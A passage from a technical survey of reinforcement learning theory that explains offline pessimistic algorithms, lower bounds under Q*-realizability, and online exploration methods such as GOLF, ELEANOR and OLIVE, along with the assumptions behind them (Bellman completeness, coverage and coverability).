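The proof uses realizability and closure for different policies. The lower bound has to be valid for every π in Π, which requires Q^π ∈ F_π. Since Q^π is its own backup, it passes the test whenever F contains it, so all-policy realizability over Π is enough for this step. For π_c, the lower bound must also be close to the true value. Let f be the function in F_πc that gives the lowest value. By the identity used earlier for the minimax algorithm, this value is too low by

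E_{d^πc}[ T^πc f − f ] / (1−γ) ≤ √C_πc · ‖f − T^πc f‖_μ / (1−γ).

This step requires closure under T^πc, because membership in F_πc guarantees that the norm on the right is small only if F contains T^πc f. If closure fails for some other policy, that policy's set may still contain functions with large Bellman errors. These functions can only reduce the policy's lower bound, which is harmless because the argument holds even if that bound is loose.

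Xie and colleagues assumed closure under T^π for every π in Π. Jiang and Xie later analyzed the same algorithm under the weaker requirement. That requirement is slightly stronger than it looks, because the user usually does not know in advance which policy the data cover. But if F is closed under T^π for several well-covered policies π, the guarantee holds against the best of them.

If a single policy in Π collected the data, its own coefficient is 1, so Xie and colleagues can promise that the output is at most slightly worse than that policy. They also replace the ratio of visits with a ratio of Bellman errors,

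max over f ∈ F of ‖f − T^π f‖²_{d^π} / ‖f − T^π f‖²_μ,

which can be small even if π visits pairs that are missing from the data, provided that the functions in F generalize to those pairs.

This algorithm has to evaluate every policy in Π, which is rarely feasible. A more practical version, Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration (PSPI), starts with random actions. In each round it finds a pessimistic function f_k for the current policy and multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η·f_k(s,a)), where η is a step size. PSPI needs closure under T^π for every policy it might produce, because the analysis uses the Bellman error of f_k under the current policy instead of under π_c. Its general bound on the loss shrinks like n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the first algorithm.

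### Penalties at every state-action pair

A simpler way to be pessimistic is to lower the value estimate wherever data are scarce. The algorithm PEVI, from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), does this in every round of fitted Q-iteration. After each regression it subtracts a penalty b_k(s,a) that is at least as large as the regression's error at that pair:

f_k⁻(s,a) = f̂_k(s,a) − b_k(s,a).

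The Bellman operator T preserves inequalities between functions, so a lower bound on the values at one step gives a lower bound at the step before. PEVI's loss compared with π_c is at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along π_c's path, so penalties elsewhere don't affect this bound. PEVI needs only ordinary regressions and no separate policy class.

However, the function that PEVI backs up is f_k⁻, which may lie outside F. For linear regression, the penalty has the form

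b(s,a) = (β/√n) · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ),

where Σ is the regularized covariance matrix of the features in the data and β sets the confidence level. The square root is not linear in φ. Closure of F covers only the backups of functions in F, so it doesn't guarantee that F contains T f_k⁻, the correct answer to the next regression.

The earlier example with a halfway action shows the failure. Three actions with features (1,0), (0,1) and (½,½) lead to states x, y and z. Each state has a single action, with the same features as the action that led there. There are no rewards, and the linear class is closed. If half the second-step data come from x and half from y, the penalty at z is only 0.71 times the penalty at x or y, because both sets of data inform the estimate at z. Suppose the estimated values are all zero and the penalty is 1 at x and y. The targets for the next regression are then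 −1, −1 and −0.71. No linear function fits all three, because one that equals −1 for the first two actions must also equal −1 for the halfway action.

Theorists therefore usually assume for such methods that F contains T f for every function f, not just those in F. For a linear class, this is the same as assuming a linear MDP. Xie and colleagues' method needs only closure over F, because it selects members of F by their value in the start state and never changes them. In linear MDPs with few actions, its bound also requires fewer samples than PEVI's by a factor of about d. However, PEVI is much easier to run and can use any regression method with reliable error bars.

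### A closed class that contains Q*

The guarantee for Xie and colleagues' method assumes that F contains the value function of every policy in Π. Fitted Q-iteration and methods derived from it estimate only Q*, and under full coverage they succeed if F is closed under T. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that no method, pessimistic or otherwise, can extend this result to partial coverage.

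They construct a family of environments and a class F of four functions. In every environment of the family, F contains Q* and is exactly closed under T, and the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy is at most 2. Yet any algorithm that comes within ε of optimal on average over the family needs at least of order

(1/ε) · min{ √|S|, 1/Δ² }

transitions. Here Δ is the value gap, the smallest difference in any state between the Q* values of the best and second-best actions. It can be any number from 0 to ¼, and the number of states |S| can be as large as desired.

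An episode has three steps. In the start state, the learner chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The learner knows neither which action is which nor how the middle states divide into groups. Each middle state has a single action, which pays nothing and leads to s_A from group A and to s_B from group B. The last step offers three actions, and its rewards follow one of two patterns:

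| Final state | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s_A, first pattern | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_A, second pattern | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| s_B, first pattern | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| s_B, second pattern | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The best final reward is 1 in all four rows, so every middle state has an optimal value of 1. Q* therefore equals 3/2 for one of the two first-step actions and 3/2 + Δ for the other. F has four members because there are two possibilities for the first step and two for the last. F is closed under the Bellman backup because backing up either last-step pattern gives 1 at every middle state, and backing up that value gives 1 plus the reward of u or v.

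The policy that collected the data chose u and v equally often and always took z at the end. The optimal policy takes the first action with the higher reward, reaches s_B and then takes z, so the data cover it well. But the data never include x or y. At s_A, one of these actions gives a reward of 1 and the other −2, so guessing between them yields −½ on average, and the learner should instead take z for a reward of 0. With z as the final action, going through group A is worth ½ and going through group B is worth 3/2 + Δ, so the learner needs to know which first action leads to B.

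The learner has two ways to find out. It could detect that the rewards of u and v differ by Δ on average, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Or, as in Foster and colleagues' construction, it could wait for a middle state to appear twice, once after the start state and once before s_A or s_B, which takes about √|S| transitions. The functions in F don't help because they assign the same value to all the middle states. With a trillion middle states and Δ = 0.0001, the bound in Liu and colleagues' proof implies that 100,000 transitions from each of the three steps still leave an average loss of at least 0.37.

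This is surprising because the learner knows Q* at the first step to within Δ before it sees any data. In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ in value. Here the loss is 1 + Δ, because Q* is the value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and the learner can't do that after reaching s_A, since it doesn't know whether x or y is the good action. Q* does not show which actions are safe, in the sense that they lead to states where the learner knows what to do.

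The value function of the policy that always ends with z does show how the middle states are divided, because it equals 0 on group A and 1 on group B. A class that satisfies all-policy realizability for the whole family would have to include one such function for every way of dividing the middle states, so the family is not a counterexample to Xie and colleagues' guarantee. Full coverage would also remove the difficulty, because the data would then show the rewards of x and y, and the wrong first action would reduce the return by only Δ.

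The factor 1/ε comes from adding a first state that leads to the hard problem with probability 4ε and otherwise to states with no decisions to make. In the basic version, complete trajectories would help the learner by showing where u leads. Liu and colleagues prevent this with the resampling device from the lower bound for trajectory data. Here the resampling action carries a penalty of 2, so the optimal policy never takes it. That policy's coefficient is still at most 4, and the bound becomes (1/ε) · min{ 2^H, √|S|, 1/Δ² }, divided by a polynomial in H.

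### Estimation and decision

To explain which extra conditions would help, Liu and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Suppose the learner has used the data to narrow F down to a confidence set F_conf that contains Q*. Let 𝓜_conf be the set of environments whose optimal value function is in F_conf. For an environment M with optimal policy π_M, let D_M(f) be the square of the total Bellman error of f along an episode of π_M in M, averaged over episodes before squaring. The learner then picks a distribution ρ over policies that minimizes

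max over M ∈ 𝓜_conf of { J_M(π_M) − E_{π∼ρ}[ J_M(π) ] − λ · max over f ∈ F_conf of D_M(f) }.

The minimum is the decision complexity, and λ > 0 is a parameter. The true environment M* is one of the candidates, so adding its penalty back gives

loss ≤ decision complexity + λ · max over f ∈ F_conf of D_M*(f).

The last maximum is the estimation error. Closure and coverage of the optimal policy together bound it by a term of order H³ · C_π* · log(|F||G|/δ)/n, but closure does not control the decision complexity. In the four-function example, the estimation error is at most Δ² even with no data, because all four functions are correct along the optimal path except for a possible error of Δ at the first step.

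The choice of ρ differs from the pessimism of earlier Q*-based methods, which pick the function in F_conf with the lowest value in the start state and follow its greedy policy. Liu and colleagues give an example with one state, two actions and two functions left in F_conf. The first function gives the actions values of 1 and 0, and the second gives them ½ − Δ and ½ + Δ. The earlier methods pick the second function because its maximum is lower, so they take the second action and lose 1 if the first function is correct. Always taking the first action would lose at most 2Δ.

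**Value gaps.** A gap in the optimal values bounds the decision complexity. The reason is easiest to see for the older form of pessimism. Let f be the function in F_conf with the lowest starting value, so that max over a of f(s₁,a) ≤ J(π*). Following f along the optimal policy's path gives

max over a of f(s₁,a) = J(π*) + E_π*[ Σ_h ( max over a of f(s_h,a) − f(s_h,a_h) ) ] + E_π*[ Σ_h (f − T f)(s_h,a_h) ].

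Each term of the first sum is at least zero, and it is at least Δ_f, the value gap of f, wherever π* and the greedy policy of f choose different actions. Since the left side is at most J(π*), the expected number of disagreements is at most the size of the last term divided by Δ_f. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a disagreement costs at most H, so

loss ≤ (H/Δ_f) · | E_π*[ Σ_h (f − T f)(s_h,a_h) ] |.

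This bound depends on Δ_f, the gap of the selected function, which may be tiny even if the gap of Q* is large. Liu and colleagues' method depends instead on the gap Δ of Q*. Its decision complexity is at most H²/(2λΔ²) plus λ times the estimation error. With λ proportional to √n, the loss shrinks like 1/√n, and the learner doesn't need to know Δ. Large gaps are plausible when there are a few distinct actions but not when actions vary continuously, since the second-best action is then almost identical to the best. For continuous actions, Liu and colleagues give a condition on linear classes that requires the value to fall at a minimum rate as the features move away from those of the best action.

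**Density ratios.** The inequality for value gaps involves only an average Bellman error under π*, without a square. A learner can therefore estimate it from single transitions if it has a class W that contains the density ratio of the optimal policy, just as in policy evaluation under full coverage. Chen and Jiang's 2022 paper on "the power of gaps" uses this approach and assumes that F contains Q*, that W contains the density ratio and that there is a value gap, but does not assume closure. Liu and colleagues say that obtaining a guarantee in terms of the gap of Q* with the 2022 method required knowing the gap or interacting further with the environment, and their own method requires neither. The estimation error is then of order B² · H⁴ · log(|F||W|/δ)/n, where B bounds the functions in W. As before, W may be hard to supply. In the four-function example, the density ratio is 2 on group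 B and 0 on group A, so a W that works for the whole family must contain a function for every possible division into groups.

The other established way to limit the decision complexity is regularization, which subtracts from the objective α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's action probabilities and those of a reference policy. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(Q*(s,a)/α), so a small error in the values causes only a small change in behaviour. Without regularization, an arbitrarily small error can switch the greedy action. Zhan and co-authors combined regularization with density ratios in 2022. Uehara and co-authors did the same in 2023 for a regularized form of Q-learning, with a sample complexity of order 1/ε⁴. Liu and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε² by showing that the loss grows with the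 square of the difference between policies. The two rates are not fully comparable, because Uehara and co-authors measured the loss in the original rewards, without the regularization penalty.

The regularization must be fairly strong for the bound to be useful. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the loss is at most the square root of the estimation error multiplied by

3 · (1 + 4H/α) · (1 + H³/α).

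With H = 10 and α = 0.1, this factor is about 12 million. The theorem still shows that regularization can be combined with closure instead of density ratios. Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used deep learning algorithm, works in this setting, and Liu and colleagues give the first guarantee for it beyond the tabular case.

### Linear classes

The four-function lower bound does not extend to linear classes. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and uses polynomially many samples, assuming only linear Bellman completeness and coverage of the comparison policy. It requires neither a value gap nor regularization.

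The difference is that linear closure under T implies closure under T^π for every linear policy, meaning every policy that is greedy for some linear function. To see this, take a weight vector w and consider the expected best value at the next state,

E[ max over a′ of ⟨φ(s′,a′), w⟩ ].

Under linear completeness, E[max_{a′} w·φ(s′,a′)] is linear in φ(s,a) for every w, so its derivative with respect to w is too. The derivative of the maximum is the feature vector of the maximizing action, so the derivative of the whole expression is E[φ(s′,π_w(s′))], where π_w is the greedy policy for w. The expected next features under π_w are thus linear in the current features, and so is the backup of any linear function under T^{π_w}. F is therefore closed under T^{π_w} and contains the value function of every linear policy, which are the conditions that policy-based pessimism needs.

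A class of four isolated functions has no such derivatives. A linear version of the class in Liu and colleagues' example would have to contain the difference between the two reward patterns. This difference has a maximum of 3 at s_A and 2 at s_B, so its backup assigns different values to groups A and B. A linear class that is closed in this environment must therefore have features that distinguish the groups, but the lower bound relies on keeping that information hidden.

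Golowich and Moitra's algorithm alternates between an actor, which proposes a policy, and a critic, which finds the lowest value for that policy consistent with the data. The critic's problem is convex and can be solved efficiently. The actor sums the weights the critic has found so far, adds random noise and acts greedily. The algorithm outputs one of the proposed policies at random. The data only need to cover the comparison policy's average feature vector at each step.

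The noise matters when closure is only approximate. If a function of w is within I of a linear expression, where I is the inherent Bellman error, its derivative may still be far from linear. Averaging over Gaussian noise of size σ limits the error in the derivative to about I/σ, up to factors of d. The noise also makes the policy worse by an amount proportional to σ. The two effects balance at σ ≈ √I, and the resulting guarantee is

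loss ≤ (coverage of π_c) · poly(d,H) · ( √I + 1/√n ).

Under full coverage and in online learning, the corresponding term is proportional to I rather than √I. If I = 0.0001, then √I = 0.01, a hundred times larger.

No algorithm can improve on the square root. Golowich and Moitra prove this with a horizon of 2, two features and four actions. In the core of their example, each state at the second step has two actions, with features (1, 1+c) and (−1, 1−c), where c is a small number that depends on the state. The reward weights are either (1,1) or (−1,1). All the second-step data lie in the direction (0,1), so the sign of the first weight can't be determined from them. A policy that flips a fair coin between the two actions has the average feature vector (0,1) and earns 1 whatever the sign is. Compared with that policy, always taking the action with the larger second feature gains only |c| from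 the second feature and may lose 1 from the first.

Flipping a coin in every state would work well if c were always of order I. The full construction adds a sequence of about 1/√I states in which c grows in steps of order I until it is of order √I. The learner has to randomize near c = 0, but at the far end of the sequence ignoring c loses about √I, so there it should choose the action with the larger second feature. Its behaviour must therefore change somewhere in between. When the inherent Bellman error is of order I, the learner may be unable to tell which of two neighbouring states a first action leads to, and a policy that acts very differently in two neighbours does badly in some environment in the family. The policy has to change gradually to avoid this, and Golowich and Moitra show that a gradual change still leaves a loss of order √I.

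The comparison policy in this proof is not optimal in its environment. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be proportional to I when the data cover the optimal policy.

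## Online exploration with Bellman completeness

A batch learner whose data cover only some policies has to be pessimistic, because it can't find out what the missing actions do. An online learner can try those actions, so most online algorithms with guarantees are optimistic instead. Among the value functions that fit the data so far, they act on the one that predicts the highest return. In the logbook example, the function that assigns 8 to running the machine and 7.7 to servicing it fits every recorded transition. An optimistic online learner acts on this function and runs the machine, which then breaks half the time. The function's backup for running is 1 + 0.9 · ½ · 8 = 4.6, not the 8 it assigns, so after enough runs the function no longer fits the data.

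The usual measure of online learning is regret, the total shortfall over K episodes:

Reg(K) = Σ_k ( J(π*) − J(π_k) ),

where π_k is the policy in episode k and J is the expected total reward from the start state. If regret grows like √K, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√K, so a random choice among the K policies loses at most ε on average once K is of order 1/ε².

Let f be a function that is optimistic at the start, so that max over a of f_1(s_1,a) ≥ J(π*), and let π_f be its greedy policy. Then

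J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ max over a of f_1(s_1,a) − J(π_f) = Σ_h E_{π_f}[ (f_h − T f_{h+1})(s_h,a_h) ].

The equality is the finite-horizon form of the identity behind the minimax algorithm. Its right side contains Bellman errors only along the path of π_f, the policy the learner is about to run. If an episode goes badly, the learner has therefore just collected data where f is wrong. To use this, an algorithm must keep its value estimate optimistic at the start of each episode and detect Bellman errors in its data.

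### Bonuses and the linear MDP assumption

The algorithm LSVI-UCB, which Jin and colleagues introduced for linear MDPs, creates optimism separately at every state-action pair. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step. At step h it regresses the labels r + max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′,a′) on the features, using all past transitions, and adds a bonus to the result:

Q_h(s,a) = min{ ⟨φ(s,a), ŵ_h⟩ + κ·√( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a) ), H }.

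Here ŵ_h is the vector of regression weights, Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over past visits plus the identity matrix, and κ scales the bonus. In the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus after n visits is κ/√(n+1). The bonus has the same form as PEVI's penalty, with the sign reversed.

The proof of optimism mirrors PEVI's argument for lower bounds. If Q_{h+1} is at least Q*_{h+1} everywhere and the bonus is larger than the regression error, then Q_h is at least Q*_h too.

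As with PEVI, the function that LSVI-UCB backs up usually lies outside the linear class, so linear completeness is not enough and the algorithm relies on the linear MDP assumption. Jin and colleagues point out that their proof needs only that the backup is linear for every function of the form above, whatever its weights, matrix and bonus size. This is two-class completeness, where F is the set of functions with bonuses and G is the set of linear functions.

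With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the regret of LSVI-UCB is at most of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithms. One factor of √d comes from the bonuses. Because the labels depend on past data, the error bound has to hold for every function the algorithm might produce. The bonuses make these functions depend on the matrix Λ_h, which has d² entries, whereas a linear function has only d weights. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) presents LSVI-UCB++, a refinement that weights the regressions by estimated variances and rarely updates its value function. Its regret is of order d√(H³K), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. For d = H = 10, this reduces the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given average regret by a factor of 100, ignoring logarithms.

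### Optimism within the linear class

ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, needs only linear completeness because it adds no bonus to the value function. Instead, before each episode it chooses the weights θ_1, …, θ_H for all steps together, so as to maximize the starting value

max over a of ⟨φ(s_1,a), θ_1⟩, subject to √( (θ_h − θ̂_h)ᵀ Λ_h (θ_h − θ̂_h) ) ≤ √α_h for every h.

In this constraint, θ̂_h is the least-squares fit to the labels θ_{h+1} produces, and α_h allows for the estimation error. ELEANOR also restricts the weights to keep the values within a fixed range, since capping them state by state would make the function non-linear. Every function it backs up is therefore linear, so under linear completeness each regression has a linear target.

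A linear function can't always be optimistic everywhere. If one state has feature +1 and another has −1, any change in the weight that raises one value lowers the other. ELEANOR is therefore optimistic only in the start state, which is enough for the regret inequality. With high probability the weights of Q* satisfy all the constraints, so the maximum is at least J(π*). Zanette and colleagues leave open how to solve the joint optimization efficiently.

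Their guarantee also covers approximate closure. If values lie between −1 and 1, every step has d features and the inherent Bellman error is I, then up to logarithms the regret is at most of order

dH√K + √d · H · I · K.

Dividing by K gives an average loss of dH/√K + √d·H·I. The first term vanishes as K grows, but the second does not depend on K, so more exploration cannot reduce it. With d = 25, H = 10 and I = 0.001, the second term is 0.05, and the first term falls to the same level after 25 million episodes, ignoring constants. With I = 0.02, the second term is 1, which makes the bound nearly useless.

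It is somewhat surprising that the floor grows only like √d. After k episodes, a misfit of I in every label can shift the prediction at a pair by as much as

I · √k · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a) ),

which is large if the data contain little in the direction of φ(s,a). But a visit to that pair adds data in exactly that direction. Over the pairs that the learner actually visits, the last factor shrinks on average like √(d/k), so the shift is about √d·I. Zanette and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two terms, so no algorithm can improve on either in the worst case except by constants and logarithms. One practical weakness is that ELEANOR needs to know I in advance.

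### GOLF

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, extended this approach from linear functions to arbitrary classes. Their algorithm is GOLF, short for "Global Optimism based on Local Fitting". Suppose the total reward of an episode and all functions in F lie between 0 and 1. GOLF starts with the confidence set B = F and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the function f^k in B with the largest starting value, max over a of f_1(s_1,a).
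2. Run the greedy policy π_k of f^k for one episode, and add the transition from each step h to a dataset D_h.
3. Redefine B as the set of all f in F that satisfy, at every step h,

L_h(f_h; f_{h+1}) − min over g ∈ G_h of L_h(g; f_{h+1}) ≤ τ,

where L_h is the squared loss from fitted Q-iteration, without discounting and summed over D_h instead of averaged.

The left side is the corrected loss of Antos and colleagues. Bellman-consistent pessimism builds its sets in the same way but uses the lowest starting value, where GOLF uses the highest. The threshold τ is of order log(|F||G|KH/δ), with covering numbers replacing |F| and |G| for infinite classes.

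The main lemma states that, with high probability, two facts hold in every episode k:

(a) B contains Q*.

(b) At every step h, Σ_{i<k} E_{π_i}[ (f^k_h − T f^k_{h+1})² ] ≤ constant · τ.

Fact (a) makes GOLF optimistic, and fact (b) means that the chosen function has small Bellman errors under all the policies that collected the data.

The proof of (a) uses realizability but not closure. When f = Q*, the labels at step h have mean Q*_h, so Q*_h is the best possible predictor. Another function in G can have a lower loss only because of sampling noise, and by at most order log(|F||G|KH/δ), so Q* passes the test.

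For (b), take any f in B. Let y_i be the label that f_{h+1} gives to the transition from episode i, and let

X_i = ( f_h(s,a) − y_i )² − ( (T f_{h+1})(s,a) − y_i )²

at the pair visited in that episode. As in the proof for fitted Q-iteration, the mean of X_i is the squared Bellman error, and its variance is at most a constant times its mean. Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply directly, because the learner chose each policy on the basis of earlier data. Freedman's inequality, a version for such sequences, shows that the total squared Bellman error is at most a constant times Σ X_i + τ. The rest is a short calculation:

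Σ X_i = L_h(f_h; f_{h+1}) − L_h(T f_{h+1}; f_{h+1})

≤ L_h(f_h; f_{h+1}) − min over g ∈ G_h of L_h(g; f_{h+1})

≤ τ.

The lemma uses closure in the second line. Because G_h contains T f_{h+1}, the minimum loss over G_h can't exceed the loss of T f_{h+1}. Without closure, f could pass the test despite large Bellman errors, as in the minimax algorithm. The third line is the definition of B.

The regret in episode k depends on the errors of f^k under π_k, but (b) bounds them only under the earlier policies π_1, …, π_{k−1}. The proof therefore also needs a limit on how often a function can be accurate under every earlier policy and wrong under the next one.

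### Bellman eluder dimension

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi express this limit as a dimension. At a given step h, call a policy π ε-independent of the policies π_1, …, π_n if some f in F has a Bellman error e = f_h − T f_{h+1} with

√( Σ_i (E_{π_i}[e])² ) ≤ ε but |E_π[e]| > ε.

In other words, the new policy reveals an error that the earlier policies barely reveal. The Bellman eluder dimension d_BE is the length of the longest sequence of greedy policies in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, each policy is ε′-independent of those before it, maximized over steps h. The dimension can also be defined with single state-action pairs in place of policies, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two values.

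For example, suppose an episode is one pull of one of m slot machines, none of which ever pays. Then Q* is zero, and the Bellman error of any function is the function itself. Let F contain the zero function and m wrong ones, where the i-th wrong function predicts 1 for machine i and 0 for the rest. Pulling the first m−1 machines gives no evidence against the last wrong function. Each machine is independent of the others, so the dimension is m, and the learner has to try every machine, much as in the tree.

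In a rescaled example from Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, the i-th wrong function predicts ½ instead of 0 for the other machines. Every wrong function then has an error of at least ½ on every machine. In an independent sequence of n machines, some wrong function must have a total squared error of at most ε′² on the first n−1, and ε′ must be below 1 because no prediction exceeds 1. That total is at least (n−1)/4, so n is at most 4 regardless of the number of machines, m. Two older measures, the eluder dimension of F itself and the Bellman rank, still grow in proportion to m.

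To turn the dimension into a regret bound, consider the episodes in which f^k has an average Bellman error above ε under its own policy π_k. Sort these policies into groups, placing each one in the first group of whose members it is independent. If π_k is not independent of a group, f^k must have a total squared error of more than ε² on that group, and by (b) this can be true of at most about τ/ε² groups. So the learner never needs more than about τ/ε² + 1 groups. None of them can have more than d_BE members, which means that at most about (τ/ε² + 1)·d_BE episodes have an error above ε. Adding up the errors of all sizes over H steps gives

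Reg(K) ≤ constant · H · √( d_BE · K · τ ).

GOLF therefore finds a policy within ε of optimal in about H²·d_BE·log(|F||G|)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. For a linear class with d features, d_BE and the logarithm of the covering number are both about d, so the regret is of order dH√K, the same as ELEANOR's.

GOLF is more a statistical result than a practical algorithm, because in every episode it must find the most optimistic function in B, which is intractable in general. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of these optimizations. Its method keeps a small weighted sample of the most informative transitions and recomputes the policy only when that sample changes. The number of optimizations then grows with a power of log K instead of with K, although each one may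 still be intractable. The regret bound keeps its √K rate. The result holds under GOLF's closure assumption, and also for an earlier algorithm with bonuses, which requires F to contain the backup of every function, including functions outside F.

### Coverability

The Bellman eluder dimension depends on F as well as on the environment. Coverability depends mainly on the environment:

C_cov = min over μ_1, …, μ_H of ( max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s,a) / μ_h(s,a) ),

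where π ranges over the greedy policies of F. There is a simpler way to compute it. At a given step, let m(s,a) be the highest probability with which any of these policies visits the pair. A distribution μ with coefficient C must satisfy μ(s,a) ≥ m(s,a)/C for every pair, and since μ sums to 1, C is at least the sum of m(s,a) over all pairs. A μ proportional to m attains this value. So C_cov is the sum of the highest visiting probabilities, at the step where that sum is largest. The sum is |A|^H for the tree, where every leaf contributes 1, and at most 400 for the earlier grid example, where the images of one cell share its probability.

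Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under Bellman completeness the regret of GOLF is at most of order

H · √( C_cov · K · log(KH|F|/δ) · log K ).

For the grid example with H = 10, a million candidate functions and ε = 0.1, this is about 55 million episodes, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms. The new analysis applies to the same algorithm. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this analysis uses only facts (a) and (b) about the confidence set, so closure matters here only through (b).

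The proof splits the episodes into two phases for each state-action pair. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023) also uses this split, in a version for partial coverage. Let μ* be the best covering distribution at a given step, d^k the distribution of visits under π_k, and N^k the sum of d^i over all earlier episodes i. A pair is in its exploration phase while N^k(s,a) is below C_cov·μ*(s,a). Every policy visits the pair with probability at most C_cov·μ*(s,a), so the expected number of visits during this phase is at most 2·C_cov·μ*(s,a). Summed over all pairs, the expected number of visits is at most 2·C_cov. Bellman errors are at most 1, so the exploration phases add at most 2·C_cov to the regret at each step, regardless of the number of episodes.

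After that the pair is in its stable phase. Write e^k for the Bellman error of f^k. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_k Σ_{s,a} d^k·|e^k| ≤ √( Σ_k Σ_{s,a} (d^k)²/N^k ) · √( Σ_k Σ_{s,a} N^k·(e^k)² ),

with both sums restricted to the stable phase. For each k, the inner sum under the second root is at most the left side of (b), so the whole expression is at most of order Kτ. Under the first root, one factor of d^k is at most C_cov·μ*(s,a). The remaining ratios d^k/N^k compare each new contribution with the running total, and for each pair they add up to order log K. Since μ* sums to 1, the first root is at most of order √(C_cov·log K). Multiplying the two roots and adding over H steps gives the bound.

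This also explains why the learner need not know the covering distribution μ*. The proof uses μ* to set how many visits to a state-action pair are enough, but GOLF never estimates it or samples from it. Every policy's visitation distribution is bounded by C_cov·μ*, which limits how much of the state-action space can be new to the learner, and optimism directs exploration to the new parts that still matter. If the learner could sample from μ*, it could run fitted Q-iteration on those samples.

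Assuming a distribution that covers only the optimal policy would not be enough, because every environment has one. The optimal policy's own visits provide it with a coefficient of 1, even in the tree, where learning takes exponentially many episodes. Xie and colleagues show that several other weak coverage conditions from batch learning also fail online. They also prove that the Bellman eluder dimension does not capture coverability optimally, and propose a broader measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, that includes both.

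### Hybrid, estimation-based and private learning

With closure under T, a learner that starts with a suitable dataset can also do without optimism. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies Hy-Q, which repeatedly runs fitted Q-iteration on a fixed dataset and all the online data so far, then runs the greedy policy to collect more. The inequality used earlier for the minimax algorithm bounds this policy's loss in terms of the Bellman errors along its own path and along the path of π*. The online data gradually control the errors along the greedy policy's path, and the fixed data control those along the path of π* if they cover it. If they cover another good policy instead, that policy can take the place of π* in the analysis. Each round needs only ordinary regressions, which require closure as in fitted Q-iteration. The guarantee also assumes a low bilinear rank, which limits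 how often new policies can reveal new errors. On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with 100,000 transitions of prior data, Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for that game.

Another family of algorithms chooses a distribution over policies by weighing the possible loss against the information an episode would provide, a trade-off measured by the decision-estimation coefficient. When such a method learns a value function instead of a full model, its bound depends on log|F| rather than the number of candidate models. A 2023 version of this model-free approach relied on optimism and had regret of order K^(2/3) over K episodes in Bellman-complete environments. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) removes the optimism and achieves regret of order √K, matching GOLF's rate. Its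 method also handles environments where the transitions stay fixed while an adversary changes the rewards, provided that the rewards are linear in known features.

Privacy matters when each episode comes from a different person, such as a patient. He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, require that changing one person's data barely affects the actions recommended to everyone else. GOLF's confidence set is hard to reconcile with this, because the algorithm keeps recomputing it from everyone's data. They instead give each f the score

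η · max over a of f_1(s_1,a) − (corrected loss of f, summed over steps),

where η sets the strength of the optimism, and draw f at random with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. They update the policy only once per batch of episodes, which limits how often each person's data are used. Under Bellman completeness and coverability, the regret is of order K^(3/5), about 4,000 over a million episodes where √K is 1,000. When transitions are deterministic and the reward arrives only as a total for the episode, a variant of their algorithm needs realizability but not closure.

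## Online exploration with realizability alone

GOLF uses closure to control squared Bellman errors. OLIVE, an older algorithm, tests average Bellman errors instead and needs only realizability. Jiang and colleagues introduced it in the same paper that restated the tree example for ordinary MDPs. Low coverability is enough for GOLF but not for OLIVE, and nobody knows whether any online algorithm can succeed when coverability is low and the class is only realizable.

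### Testing average errors

For a policy π, a function f and a step h, the average Bellman error is

𝓔_h(π, f) = E[ f_h(s_h,a_h) − r_h − max over a′ of f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a′) ],

where π chooses the actions before step h and a_h is the greedy action of f. The average contains no square, so the double-sampling problem does not arise. In the three-state example, the true values miss every label at s by 0.5, but these errors cancel on average. Q* has an average error of zero under every policy, so only sampling noise can count against it.

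OLIVE stands for "Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination". It starts with all of F and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the surviving function f with the highest predicted starting value. Run its greedy policy π_f for a batch of episodes and estimate 𝓔_h(π_f, f) at every step h.
2. If these estimates add up to at most 5ε/8, stop and output π_f.
3. Otherwise, pick a step h where the estimate is at least 5ε/(8H). Run π_f again, but with a uniformly random action at step h. Use these episodes to estimate 𝓔_h(π_f, g) for every surviving g, and discard each g whose estimate is larger than ε/(12H√M) in absolute value.

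Here M is the Bellman rank, defined below. Because the action in the third step is random, one batch of episodes can test every function. With four actions, the greedy action of g is chosen in about a quarter of the episodes, so the estimate gives those episodes a weight of four and the others a weight of zero. This weighting multiplies the number of episodes needed by about |A|.

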